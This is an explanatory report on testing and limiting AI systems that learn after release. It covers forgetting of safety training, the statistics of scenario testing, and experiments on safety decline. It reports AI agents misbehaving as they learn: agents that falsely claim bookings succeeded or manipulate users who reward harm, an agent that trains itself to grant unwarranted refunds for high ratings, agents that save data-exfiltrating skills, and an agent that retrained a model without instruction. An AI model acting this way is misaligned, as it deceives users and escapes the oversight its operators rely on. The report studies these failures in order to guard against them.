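# Testing and limiting AI systems that keep learning after release

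## What a continually learning system is and why its test results expire

A continually learning AI system is one whose behaviour keeps changing automatically after release as a result of its own experience. That experience may be a long conversation, stored notes about a customer, or a batch of corrections from staff. Developers and regulators judge AI systems largely by pre-release tests, which are useful to the public only if the released system still behaves like the one tested. Continual learning makes this less certain because ordinary use alone can change the system's behaviour.

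A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, until the network performs well. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers of large language models (networks trained on text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) then usually adjust the weights further so that the model behaves appropriately, often using people's ratings of its answers.

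Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops changing the model's weights. The value of the tests depends on this step, because it ensures that users get the same model that testers examined. The developer can still collect feedback, train a successor, test it and swap it in. Between swaps, the model learns nothing from its users, so its test results stay valid.

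### Levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts systems by where experience changes them. A frozen system carries nothing over from one query to the next. A downloaded copy of Qwen3, a language model with published weights, works this way if a program sends it one unrelated question at a time.

In-context learning lasts for a single session. The conversation so far sits in the model's context window, the text it processes before producing each answer, so a correction in the third message affects the tenth. ChatGPT does this in every conversation. In storage-based learning, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. One example is Claude's memory, which Transformer describes as a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file.

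Parameter-based learning changes the model's weights. *CLaaS* (2026), a research system, collects records of an AI agent's live work, trains on them in the background and loads the updated weights into the running server. A single product can combine several learning mechanisms.

Pacchiardi and colleagues express the difference between frozen and learning systems with the formula p(y | z, x), the probability that a system gives output y to input x. Here z stands for everything the system carries from its past (earlier messages, stored memories and weights). In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of possible answers for every user on every day. In a learning system z changes over time. A release test samples answers at the starting value of z, but a customer in week ten gets answers drawn at some later value, and testers cannot tell from the test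 result alone how far apart the two are. A snapshot is the system held at one value of z, so that testers can treat it as a fixed object. An update is any change to weights, stored memory, skills or rules that comes from learning.

Barez uses "continual learning" only for changes to the weights and leaves out memory and document retrieval, because the remedies differ. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. This report includes memory and retrieval in the term, because a stored note can make a release test out of date just as a changed weight can.

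Engineering can partly ease the problem of repair. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for compressed models, whose files round every weight to one of a few permitted values. The method confines each update to the gaps left by the rounding and stores it as a separate file, so subtracting that file restores the released model exactly. This removes the useful parts of an update along with the harmful ones, and it helps only if somebody knows which update did the damage.

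Stores and weights can change centrally or user by user. Central learning updates one model for everyone, so one customer's case can alter the answer another customer gets. Per-user learning gives each person a copy of the model, or at least a memory, that develops separately. A shop with one model that changes nightly has one new snapshot to test each morning. If it kept a separate learning model for each of its 40,000 customers, it would have 40,000 snapshots to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every step ideal, but infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn often and separately for each user. They propose studying the paths along which behaviour develops instead.

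They also exclude ordinary version releases and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) that a user starts on purpose. In both cases a person has decided on the change. But a company that retrains its model every week from its own logs, through a pipeline nobody inspects, is doing something very close to continual learning, even if each week's model has a new version number.

### Catastrophic forgetting

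Changing a network's weights can make it lose facts or skills it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because a network stores many facts and skills in the same weights, so training on a new task can push those weights away from the values an old task needed.

Industry has a practical need for continual learning. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The prediction model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones still in production, and high-volume plants generate too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate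 model for each configuration.

Liu and colleagues measured forgetting in language models by teaching them batches of new facts one after another. After five later updates, retention of the first batch was 19.3%. Mixing a sample of the earlier material into each new round raised retention to 84.8%. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan considers forgetting less of an issue now, partly because of this method, called rehearsal or replay. Chan also credits the spare capacity of large models and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

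Rehearsal also has drawbacks. In one of Liu and colleagues' six-batch runs, the model retained old facts but learned new ones less and less well, and its score on a fresh batch fell from 0.761 to 0.376. Abilities outside the training material declined too. By the end of the cycle, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, had dropped 13.7 points.

Further training can erode a model's safety training just as it can erode anything else the model has learned. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that hold everything else, and Barez points out that "safety weights" are not separate from "capability weights". Rehearsal mainly protects what the rehearsed sample contains, so if the sample is all product facts, the model may lose its refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) applies the term "catastrophic forgetting" to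 alignment because further training on harmless data can weaken safety behaviour that a model had already learned. Developers can't solve this by adding safety examples without limit, because in the paper's experiments too many of them led models to reject harmless queries.

Some of the difficulty remains even when the weights are fixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several ways of adapting language models to a sequence of changing tasks. Methods that revise the model's prompt but not its weights adapted quickly to each new stage, then did worse on future ones.

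### How far such systems are in use

In-context learning and memory are common in chat products, but weight changes driven by use are much rarer. In January 2026, Barez wrote that continual learning in the narrow sense had not arrived at scale for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and judged it still fairly distant. In March, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) likewise noted that developers ship a static model and discard the experience its use produces. Investors and researchers were by then trying to change this. In February, Fortune (2026) reported on a group of new laboratories pursuing continuous learning, including Adaption Labs and Core Automation, which former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded.

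Companies have put frequent retraining for narrow jobs into commercial use. The startup Trajectory supplies it to Decagon, which builds customer-support agents. According to WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, from May 2026, Trajectory logs cases where Decagon's agent falls short, such as a return that a human has to take over, and uses them to train a new model as often as every week. The coding tool Cursor was already improving its models from user interactions in a similar way. Trajectory's models don't change between updates, and WIRED notes that critics could argue for that reason that this isn't continual learning. The founders want to update the models daily, then perhaps hourly or after every interaction, possibly with a separate model for each person.

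By November the approach had spread somewhat. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, relaying a TechCrunch report, said Trajectory was opening its platform to the public and that Rogo and Harvey, a legal AI company, were already using it to train models. Another startup, Engram, trains small added sets of weights on documents and interactions, as its founders explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

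Weight changes may never become the main way AI systems learn after release. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the case that they could prove unnecessary, since a model could learn a job without them if its context window can hold six months of work. Its behaviour would still come to differ from what testers saw on the first day.

### A refund assistant that learns every night

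Suppose a shop's assistant may grant refunds of up to $200 within 60 days of purchase and must pass every other case to staff. Staff decisions on those cases, and any corrections to the assistant's own decisions, go into a training set as the right answers. Each night the assistant trains on that set, which changes its weights. The same model serves all customers. Before release, testers gave it 1,000 cases, including 200 outside the rule, and it passed all 200 to staff.

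The drift begins with clerks serving customers well. If a parcel arrives two weeks late, a clerk who has checked the courier's records is free to grant a refund on day 66. Suppose staff approve 70 of the 100 refund requests made between day 61 and day 70 over a month.

The nightly training data include the customer's message, the date, the amount and the outcome, but not the courier's records. A refund is usually the right answer in these data when a request is a few days late, so training shifts the model's weights towards granting such requests without teaching it the reason. If the model comes to give the more likely answer every time, it will grant all 100 such requests the following month, including about 30 that staff would have refused.

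After that, nobody corrects the 30 mistakes, because clerks never see refunds that the assistant grants by itself. Staff still handle later or larger cases, but clerks make exceptions there too, and the same process can begin again at day 75. The release report still shows 200 correct results out of 200. Every staff decision was reasonable at the time, and no customer tried to manipulate anything.

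Barez describes something similar happening to an imaginary coding assistant. Users push back when it refuses a request, and many of them turn out to have legitimate reasons. Because the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it refuses less and less. Barez argues that evaluators tested a fixed version of the assistant, while users get one that keeps changing.

Repeating the test after each update is cheap for one narrow assistant and 1,000 cases, and it would catch this drift if the cases include late requests with a sympathetic story, but it does not scale well. Chan observes that current evaluation methods for large models cost too much to run continually, and warns that a model that learns during a test may adapt to it. Liu and colleagues identify loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the limiting factor for learning after release. Their method allows the released file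 to be recovered bit for bit, but they do not claim that the release's validation carries over to the updated model.

### Scenario tests and written limits

Scenario testing means running a system through many described situations and comparing what it does with what it should do. Each scenario specifies the user, the input, the setting, the tools available and the history. For the refund assistant, one scenario might be a regular customer who asks on day 66 for a $180 refund on a kettle that arrived late, after the model has trained on a month of staff exceptions. That training history may determine the result, though a tester of a frozen assistant could leave it out.

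A use boundary is a set of written limits on who may use a system, for what purposes and on which inputs, and on what actions the system may take. The shop's boundary lets only its own customers use the assistant, and only for refund requests on the shop's orders. The assistant may only grant a refund within the $200 and 60-day rule or pass the case on. Learning limits are written limits on what a system may learn from, what may change, how fast and by how much. The shop might let the assistant learn from corrections to its wording but not from discretionary refunds, allow one update a night, and cap the share of test cases on which a new version differs from the released one.

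In the example, the written use boundary never changed. The assistant crossed it because no learning limit kept the clerks' exceptions out of the training data. Both kinds of limit are easy to write down, but it is harder to say what each of them, and scenario testing, would require of a system whose weights change from day to day, and how the shop's manager could know each day that the limits still hold.

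## What controlled experiments show about safety when systems learn

The refund assistant is invented, but researchers have put real systems through a similar process. They test a system, let it learn, and repeat the test. The better experiments also include a comparison, such as a copy that does the same tasks without learning from them, because scores can change for reasons other than learning. Researchers often measure the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a system declines, and the attack success rate, which is the share that it carries out. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a system can try to comply and fail.

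### Four routes to unsafe behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running code, browsing or calling other software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean learning that makes an agent harmful without anyone intending it. They looked for it in the agent's weights, its memory, the tools it builds for itself, and its workflow, which is the series of steps the system follows for each task.

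Shao and colleagues tested the effect of updating a model's weights through self-training, in which the model generates its own practice material. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns by trying to solve them. Every model that trained on self-generated data scored lower on safety afterwards, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero on two models for 200 training steps, testing safety every 10 steps, and saw a gradual decline rather than a single drop. Several of the starting models were "base" versions, which have not yet been trained to refuse requests, so they had less safety to lose. SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on its own recent failures, is a more telling case because it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training but did neither afterwards.

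Memory can have a similar effect while the weights stay fixed. SE-Agent is a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past work. Shao and colleagues had a version running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through three rounds of ordinary software problems, and then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of such requests without its notes and 54.4% with them. Attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

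Another of their simulations resembles the shop's assistant. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and stored each case along with the customer's rating, while the researchers tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady until round 60 and then abruptly became much less safe. The researchers found a likely cause in the logs. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. One simulation with ten queries can't show that such collapses are typical, but it does show that a good test result at round 50 may no longer hold at round 60.

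The researchers tested for the same weakness more widely with 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a record of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned high ratings before over what the user or the business needed. Without the record, no model did so in any case.

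The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to build a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. The second called for the same tool in a riskier setting, such as unpacking an archive rigged to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. This figure does not measure a change in safety, and an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

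The program AFlow spent 20 iterations rearranging an agent's workflow to improve its coding scores. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow looked harmless because it only produced three answers and picked the best. But the selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious software could also be the most dangerous.

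The repairs tested helped only partly. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. An instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules cut the attack success rate against SE-Agent from 20.6% to 13.1%. A safety instruction at AFlow's selection step cut the attack success rate from 83.1% to 77.5%.

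Learning can also begin without anyone planning it. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports a September 2026 finding by the lab Irregular that an agent maintaining an AI application retrained the application's model without being told to.

### Unsafe successes that agents save as skills

Many agents now save procedures that worked, usually as text files called skills, and reuse them for similar tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. A user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local configuration files to a team address, and to save it as the standard setup. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and installs a script that sends private settings to an outside address. Without the skill,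 the agent handles the same request safely.

This kind of harm occurs only if the agent writes the unsafe procedure into a skill, later retrieves that skill, and follows it. To observe each step, Mao and colleagues built 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. The first 18 tasks alternate between sets of three malicious tasks and sets of three related harmless ones, and the agent updates its skills after each set. The researchers then delete everything except the skill library and give the agent the last three tasks, all harmless, in a new session. They tested 21 combinations of an agent product and a method of writing skills, all on the same underlying model. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there.

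Agents that ran the same tasks without updating their skills did almost no harm in the new session. In a second comparison, the agents kept learning, but from harmless tasks instead of malicious ones, and average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Mao and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from skill evolution itself. The second comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that saved skills carry harm forward but nearly all of the harm in these tests came from malicious tasks.

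In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, a few malicious tasks caused most of the increase in harm. The first three raised harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. The starting figure of 16.0% fits poorly with the near-zero harm of agents that never updated their skills, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Mixing harmless tasks into the same update made little difference. Measuring usefulness would not have alerted a developer to the problem, since learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17.

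SafeEvolve, the repair that Mao and colleagues propose, acts at two points. When the agent writes a skill, a critic rates its risk and marks the dangerous passages, and a second component may delete or narrow those passages but never add text. When the agent later searches its library, SafeEvolve ranks useful, low-risk skills first and retires skills whose use has led to harm. On OpenClaw, one of the agents, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%, and the share of tasks in which the agent loaded unsafe skills fell from 35.3% to 8.7%. SafeEvolve also cut the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 53.3% to 40.7%, because some deletions removed steps that later tasks needed. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts an edit only if the skill still works on a sample of harmless tasks. With this variant, harm occurred in 5.3% of tasks, and the agent completed 52.0% of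 harmless tasks.

An existing rule-based security add-on, SecureClaw, did about as well, with a 4.7% harm rate and a 60.0% completion rate. With 150 tasks, 4.0%, 4.7% and 5.3% are six, seven and eight harmful outcomes. These counts are too close to rank the three. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that the agent seldom loaded unsafe skills, whereas under SecureClaw it did so in 24.7% of tasks. No method did much to stop the malicious tasks, and OpenClaw carried out about two-thirds of them whichever protection it had.

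### Emergent misalignment, a one-off analogue

Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on quite different ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The model then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on matters unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not appear in their comparison models, which were trained either on secure code or on insecure code that the prompts requested for teaching purposes. So the insecure code alone does not explain the effect, and the context in which the model learned to produce it must matter.

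Pacchiardi and colleagues cite this as a hint of what continual learning might do, alongside a less serious case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model mention goblins more often. The experiment is only an analogue, because the researchers deliberately trained on a set of bad examples they had chosen. A product that keeps learning takes in whatever its users and staff supply, most of it harmless, through many small updates that nobody selects by hand. Bad examples might then be too diluted to have any broad effect, or their effects might build up over months, and a one-off experiment cannot show which would happen.

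If something similar happened to the refund assistant, a test set that covered only refunds would miss it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied considerably between test questions, so a handful of general questions could miss it too.

Stopping training early might help keep a model aligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses copies saved during training to show that models master the task they are learning before they become misaligned. A developer who fine-tunes once can stop at that point, but a system that trains every night has no natural stopping point. Changing the pace of learning is not an obvious substitute for stopping early. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong runs that were better aligned for a similar training loss (the error that training tries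 to reduce).

### Harmless lessons, one after another

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado come closer to continual learning in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and tested each model on 240 harmful requests. Average attack success rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama, and every order left both models less safe than before.

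The order of the training tasks still made a large difference. Right after Llama trained on science questions, attacks on it succeeded 10.4% of the time if that task came first and 47.7% on average if it came last. A developer therefore can't certify training on each task separately and assume the results hold for any order.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared ways of preventing the loss. Each method mixes 500 stored safety examples into every task's 5,000 training examples. One trains the model on prepared answers, with refusals for the harmful requests and helpful replies to the harmless ones. Another, distillation, pulls the model's outputs on the stored examples back towards the original model's. They also measured how often each model refused harmless requests that merely look dangerous. The results below are averages over three of the six orders.

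| Version of the model | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| After three tasks, no protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With prepared answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

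Without protection, the models refused fewer requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and users might well see that as an improvement. Prepared answers nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of these harmless ones. Distillation kept each model's behavior close to what it was at the start, including its faults, so Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. Distillation suits a system whose released version was already acceptable. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so a developer who tracked only those scores would not notice that a model had begun to refuse too little or too much.

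Checking the network's internals would not have shown which model was safer either. Researchers can often find a pattern of activity inside a model that goes with refusing. Distillation preserved this pattern almost perfectly in Mistral, with a similarity to the original of 0.976, where 1 means identical. Prepared answers reduced the similarity to 0.718 but produced a far safer model.

Three tasks are few compared with a year of nightly updates, and protection may wear off. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested several defences that work during fine-tuning. They all delayed the loss of safety, but attack success kept rising as training went on. The rise was steepest with deliberately harmful training data and milder with maths and code. *SafeAnchor* (2026) points out that earlier defences were designed for a single round of adaptation, not for damage that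 adds up over many.

### Memories that pile up

Stored memory can become a risk even if nobody plants anything harmful in it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant at a medical practice that keeps notes on one diabetic patient's treatment. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant finds those notes and includes the first patient's details in its reply.

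To measure how memory affects safety, researchers replayed thousands of routine office messages to an AI system and took a snapshot of its memory after every 200. At each snapshot, they asked the system and a copy with no memory the same 40 questions, without letting the system store them. They counted a violation only when the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

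Violations generally became more frequent as memory grew. On simulated records from a medical practice and a university registrar, the designs that search widely through old material reached violation rates of 30% to 50%. Shuffling the messages changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove it, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. A design that favoured recent messages stayed roughly flat, often at 10% to 20%. This gives some experimental support for limiting learning by capping how long a system keeps its memories, though a shop would lose any useful history it discarded.

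In a second experiment, they filled the memories of software agents with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine developer notes and checked whether the agents exposed planted passwords. Exposure increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. Exposure depended on the platform as well as the model. With GPT-5.4, it levelled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on another. Warnings in the prompt may not be enough to prevent such failures. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found fixed prompt-based defences insufficient when biased or misleading material enters an agent's memory.

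### Learning from approval

A system that learns from its users needs some sign of which answers were good, and the easiest sign to collect is whether people seem pleased. In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Before training, the model's behavior on this task was almost entirely acceptable. Within a few rounds, it was learning to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

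When only 2% of users in simulated therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise such users and encourage them, while treating everyone else properly. A test on average users would have missed this behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced it but improved scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Filtering the training conversations with another model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Developers have also encountered the problem outside simulations. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, calls models of user approval unsuitable as a direct training target.

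Nightly learning can end well. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed a small model that shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study included 127 separate runs of up to a year. It measured success at the task, not safety, but the model learned on the same schedule as the refund assistant. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on held-out tasks rose from 15 to 64 out of 100 in two weeks and was 61 after a year, although only one run lasted that long. When the model judged its own work using the user's comments, five runs peaked at an average of 52 within a week and ended the year at 5.

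In another condition, a separate model judged from users' reactions which attempts had succeeded. Much of the damage came from users' politeness, because the judge counted failed attempts as successes when users responded with warm thanks. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, having learned from between one and three such cases. A stricter version used only reactions that clearly indicated whether the attempt had worked. Four of its five runs did well for two weeks, but their scores fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60 because there were too few reliable examples to sustain what the model had learned.

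Kongsilp then ran a customer-service test in which customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. In this test, 80% of the lessons that the stricter version accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Even training on true outcomes lowered the overall score, so accurate feedback does not guarantee improvement. The shop's staff can check a courier's records, so their corrections are better evidence than a customer's thanks, but they never see the refunds that the assistant grants on its own.

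### Cause and frequency

These experiments can establish that learning caused a change, and often by which route, because the researchers control what the system learns from. When Mao and colleagues delete everything but the skill library, new harm can only have come through the library. Because of that same control, the percentages don't estimate how often harm occurs in real use. Half of the tasks that Mao and colleagues' agents learned from were malicious. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose many of their questions because at least one memory design had already failed on them, and they warn against reading the rates as prevalence. A random sample of questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

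Average harm across deployed systems could be much lower than in experiments with malicious tasks. Suppose one skill library in a hundred takes in malicious tasks like those of Mao and colleagues, and the other 99 resemble their comparison with harmless tasks. Harm would then average about 1.6% across all the libraries, barely above the 1.5% for those given harmless tasks. Estimating the real figure would require records from deployed systems of how often unsafe lessons arise and how often a later request retrieves them.

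Such records show how often something happened but not whether learning caused it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on one mailbox from the American energy company Enron, using emails from the months before the company collapsed in 2001. Violations increased over time, but they also increased for a copy of the assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

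## How much scenario testing can establish before release

A good test result can stop holding as the system learns, but a developer also needs to know how much the result established when the test was run. The simplest case is a single snapshot of the system, which testers can query as often as they like without changing it.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a snapshot mishandles a fraction p of the requests it receives, and testers draw n requests independently from the same stream. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at luck that occurs 5% of the time. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run then solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

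p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit for its failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. With 10 tests the exact limit is 25.9% and the rule gives 30%, but with 1,000 tests the two hardly differ.

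Before release, the refund assistant correctly passed on all 200 cases outside its rule. Its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15 wrongly granted refunds in every 1,000 such requests. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need to run 2,995 tests without a failure. If one test failed, it would need about 4,740 tests in total to show the same limit.

The limit applies only to the snapshot that the testers examined. An assistant that changes every night needs 2,995 new test results every night, or about 1.1 million a year. An assistant can also have a low overall failure rate while failing every request of an uncommon kind. If one request in 2,000 concerns a gift that somebody else bought, the assistant could get all of those wrong and still have an overall failure rate of 0.05%. A shop that wanted the 0.1% limit for each of 20 classes of scenario would need about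 22 million tests a year. A program can score these tests by comparing the date and the amount with the rule, but a doctor might have to read every answer from an assistant that gives medical advice.

The shop can reasonably count yesterday's tests towards tonight's total only if the update barely changed the assistant's behaviour, which is what the shop is trying to find out. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, considers how prior information can enter the calculation when no failures have been seen. If 2,000 of yesterday's clean tests were as informative about tonight's model as new ones, the shop would need only 995 more. Nightly testing also gives bad versions many chances to pass by luck, so a limit calculated for one night's testing does not cover a whole year of it.

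### Test miles for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars, with each mile as a test. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

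That is the easiest version of the task because it assumes perfect driving. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure the cars' failure rate to within 20%, and the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is 20% lower than the human rate, if it really is.

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
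| No worse than human drivers, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driving 11 billion miles would take the same fleet about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and that developers must also use methods such as simulation and scenario testing.

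Ten years later, self-driving cars have driven those miles, though mostly after release. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An improvement that large takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than the 20% improvement in the table. The effect on deaths is still harder to judge. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts too. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

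These miles also cover more than one version of the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) analyses 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. Waymo used three software versions in that period, so each averaged under 40 million miles. It approves each release candidate against separate safety criteria rather than accumulated miles, and uses the road record afterwards to check that process. A system that changes every night would have only a day's record for each version.

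The formula also requires tests that resemble real use, and test driving did not always meet that condition. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2025) discusses a driverless service in San Francisco whose early test areas had a lower crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the cars spent more time in dense districts, and the crash risk of the places where they drove rose to over 30% above the county rate. A count of safe miles from the test period would have overstated the service's safety.

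A shop can make the same mistake with requests. If its testers write 2,995 versions of one complaint about a kettle, they learn little more than they would from one test. Test cases must also stay out of the training data, as the University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a guide to gathering safety evidence, requires. The shop has to check this daily for the refund assistant, because once a clerk's correction of a test case enters the nightly training set, a correct answer to that case may show only that the model has memorised it.

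### Choosing scenarios

A random sample of past requests is the right basis for estimating how often the assistant fails in expected use, but it is a poor way to find rare problems. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 requests has about a 26% chance of appearing among 2,995 random tests. If mishandling it would be seriously harmful, testers have to write the scenario themselves, such as one in which a thief has taken over a customer's account.

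Attacks need separate treatment because attackers choose their requests. A trick that works with only one wording in a million can still cause the shop regular losses if a fraudster finds that wording and uses it every day. The result of an attack test therefore depends on the skill and persistence of the people trying to break the system, and the percentage of failed attempts is a poor guide to future losses. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, propose working from a list of known types of failure, since engineers otherwise test for whatever occurs to them, though a list helps mainly with problems somebody has already seen.

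A test program can include both hand-picked and random scenarios, but the shop should report their results separately. It can't use a set that is half fraud attempts to estimate how often ordinary customers get the wrong answer.

Failures may also depend on combinations of features. The shop could describe each request by ten features, such as the product, the amount, the reason for the return and the time since purchase, with five possible values for each. That makes 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one per second, testing them all would take 113 days, during which the assistant would change 113 times.

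Pairwise testing reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of values from different features appear together in some test. Two features with five values each have 25 pairs, and one test can contain only one of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. Each test also contains a pair for every other two features, so the same tests can cover those pairs too. For up to six such features, 25 tests are enough, and ten features need a few more. Covering every combination of values from three features takes at least 125 tests, and from four features at least 625.

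*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) shows how to measure the coverage of an existing test set. In its example, a system has four on-off features and therefore 24 possible pairs of values. The tests contain 19 of them, so pairwise coverage is 79%, and the tester can add tests that contain the five missing pairs.

The case for testing only pairs of values comes from experience with ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues cite a series of studies in which one or two input values caused most failures, with progressively fewer failures depending on three or more. LogiGear Magazine gives the example of a router that fails only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. The failure comes from a faulty instruction that runs under those two conditions, so any test that meets both exposes it, whatever the other settings are. But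 pairwise tests are very unlikely to find a failure that needs an unusual combination of three or four values.

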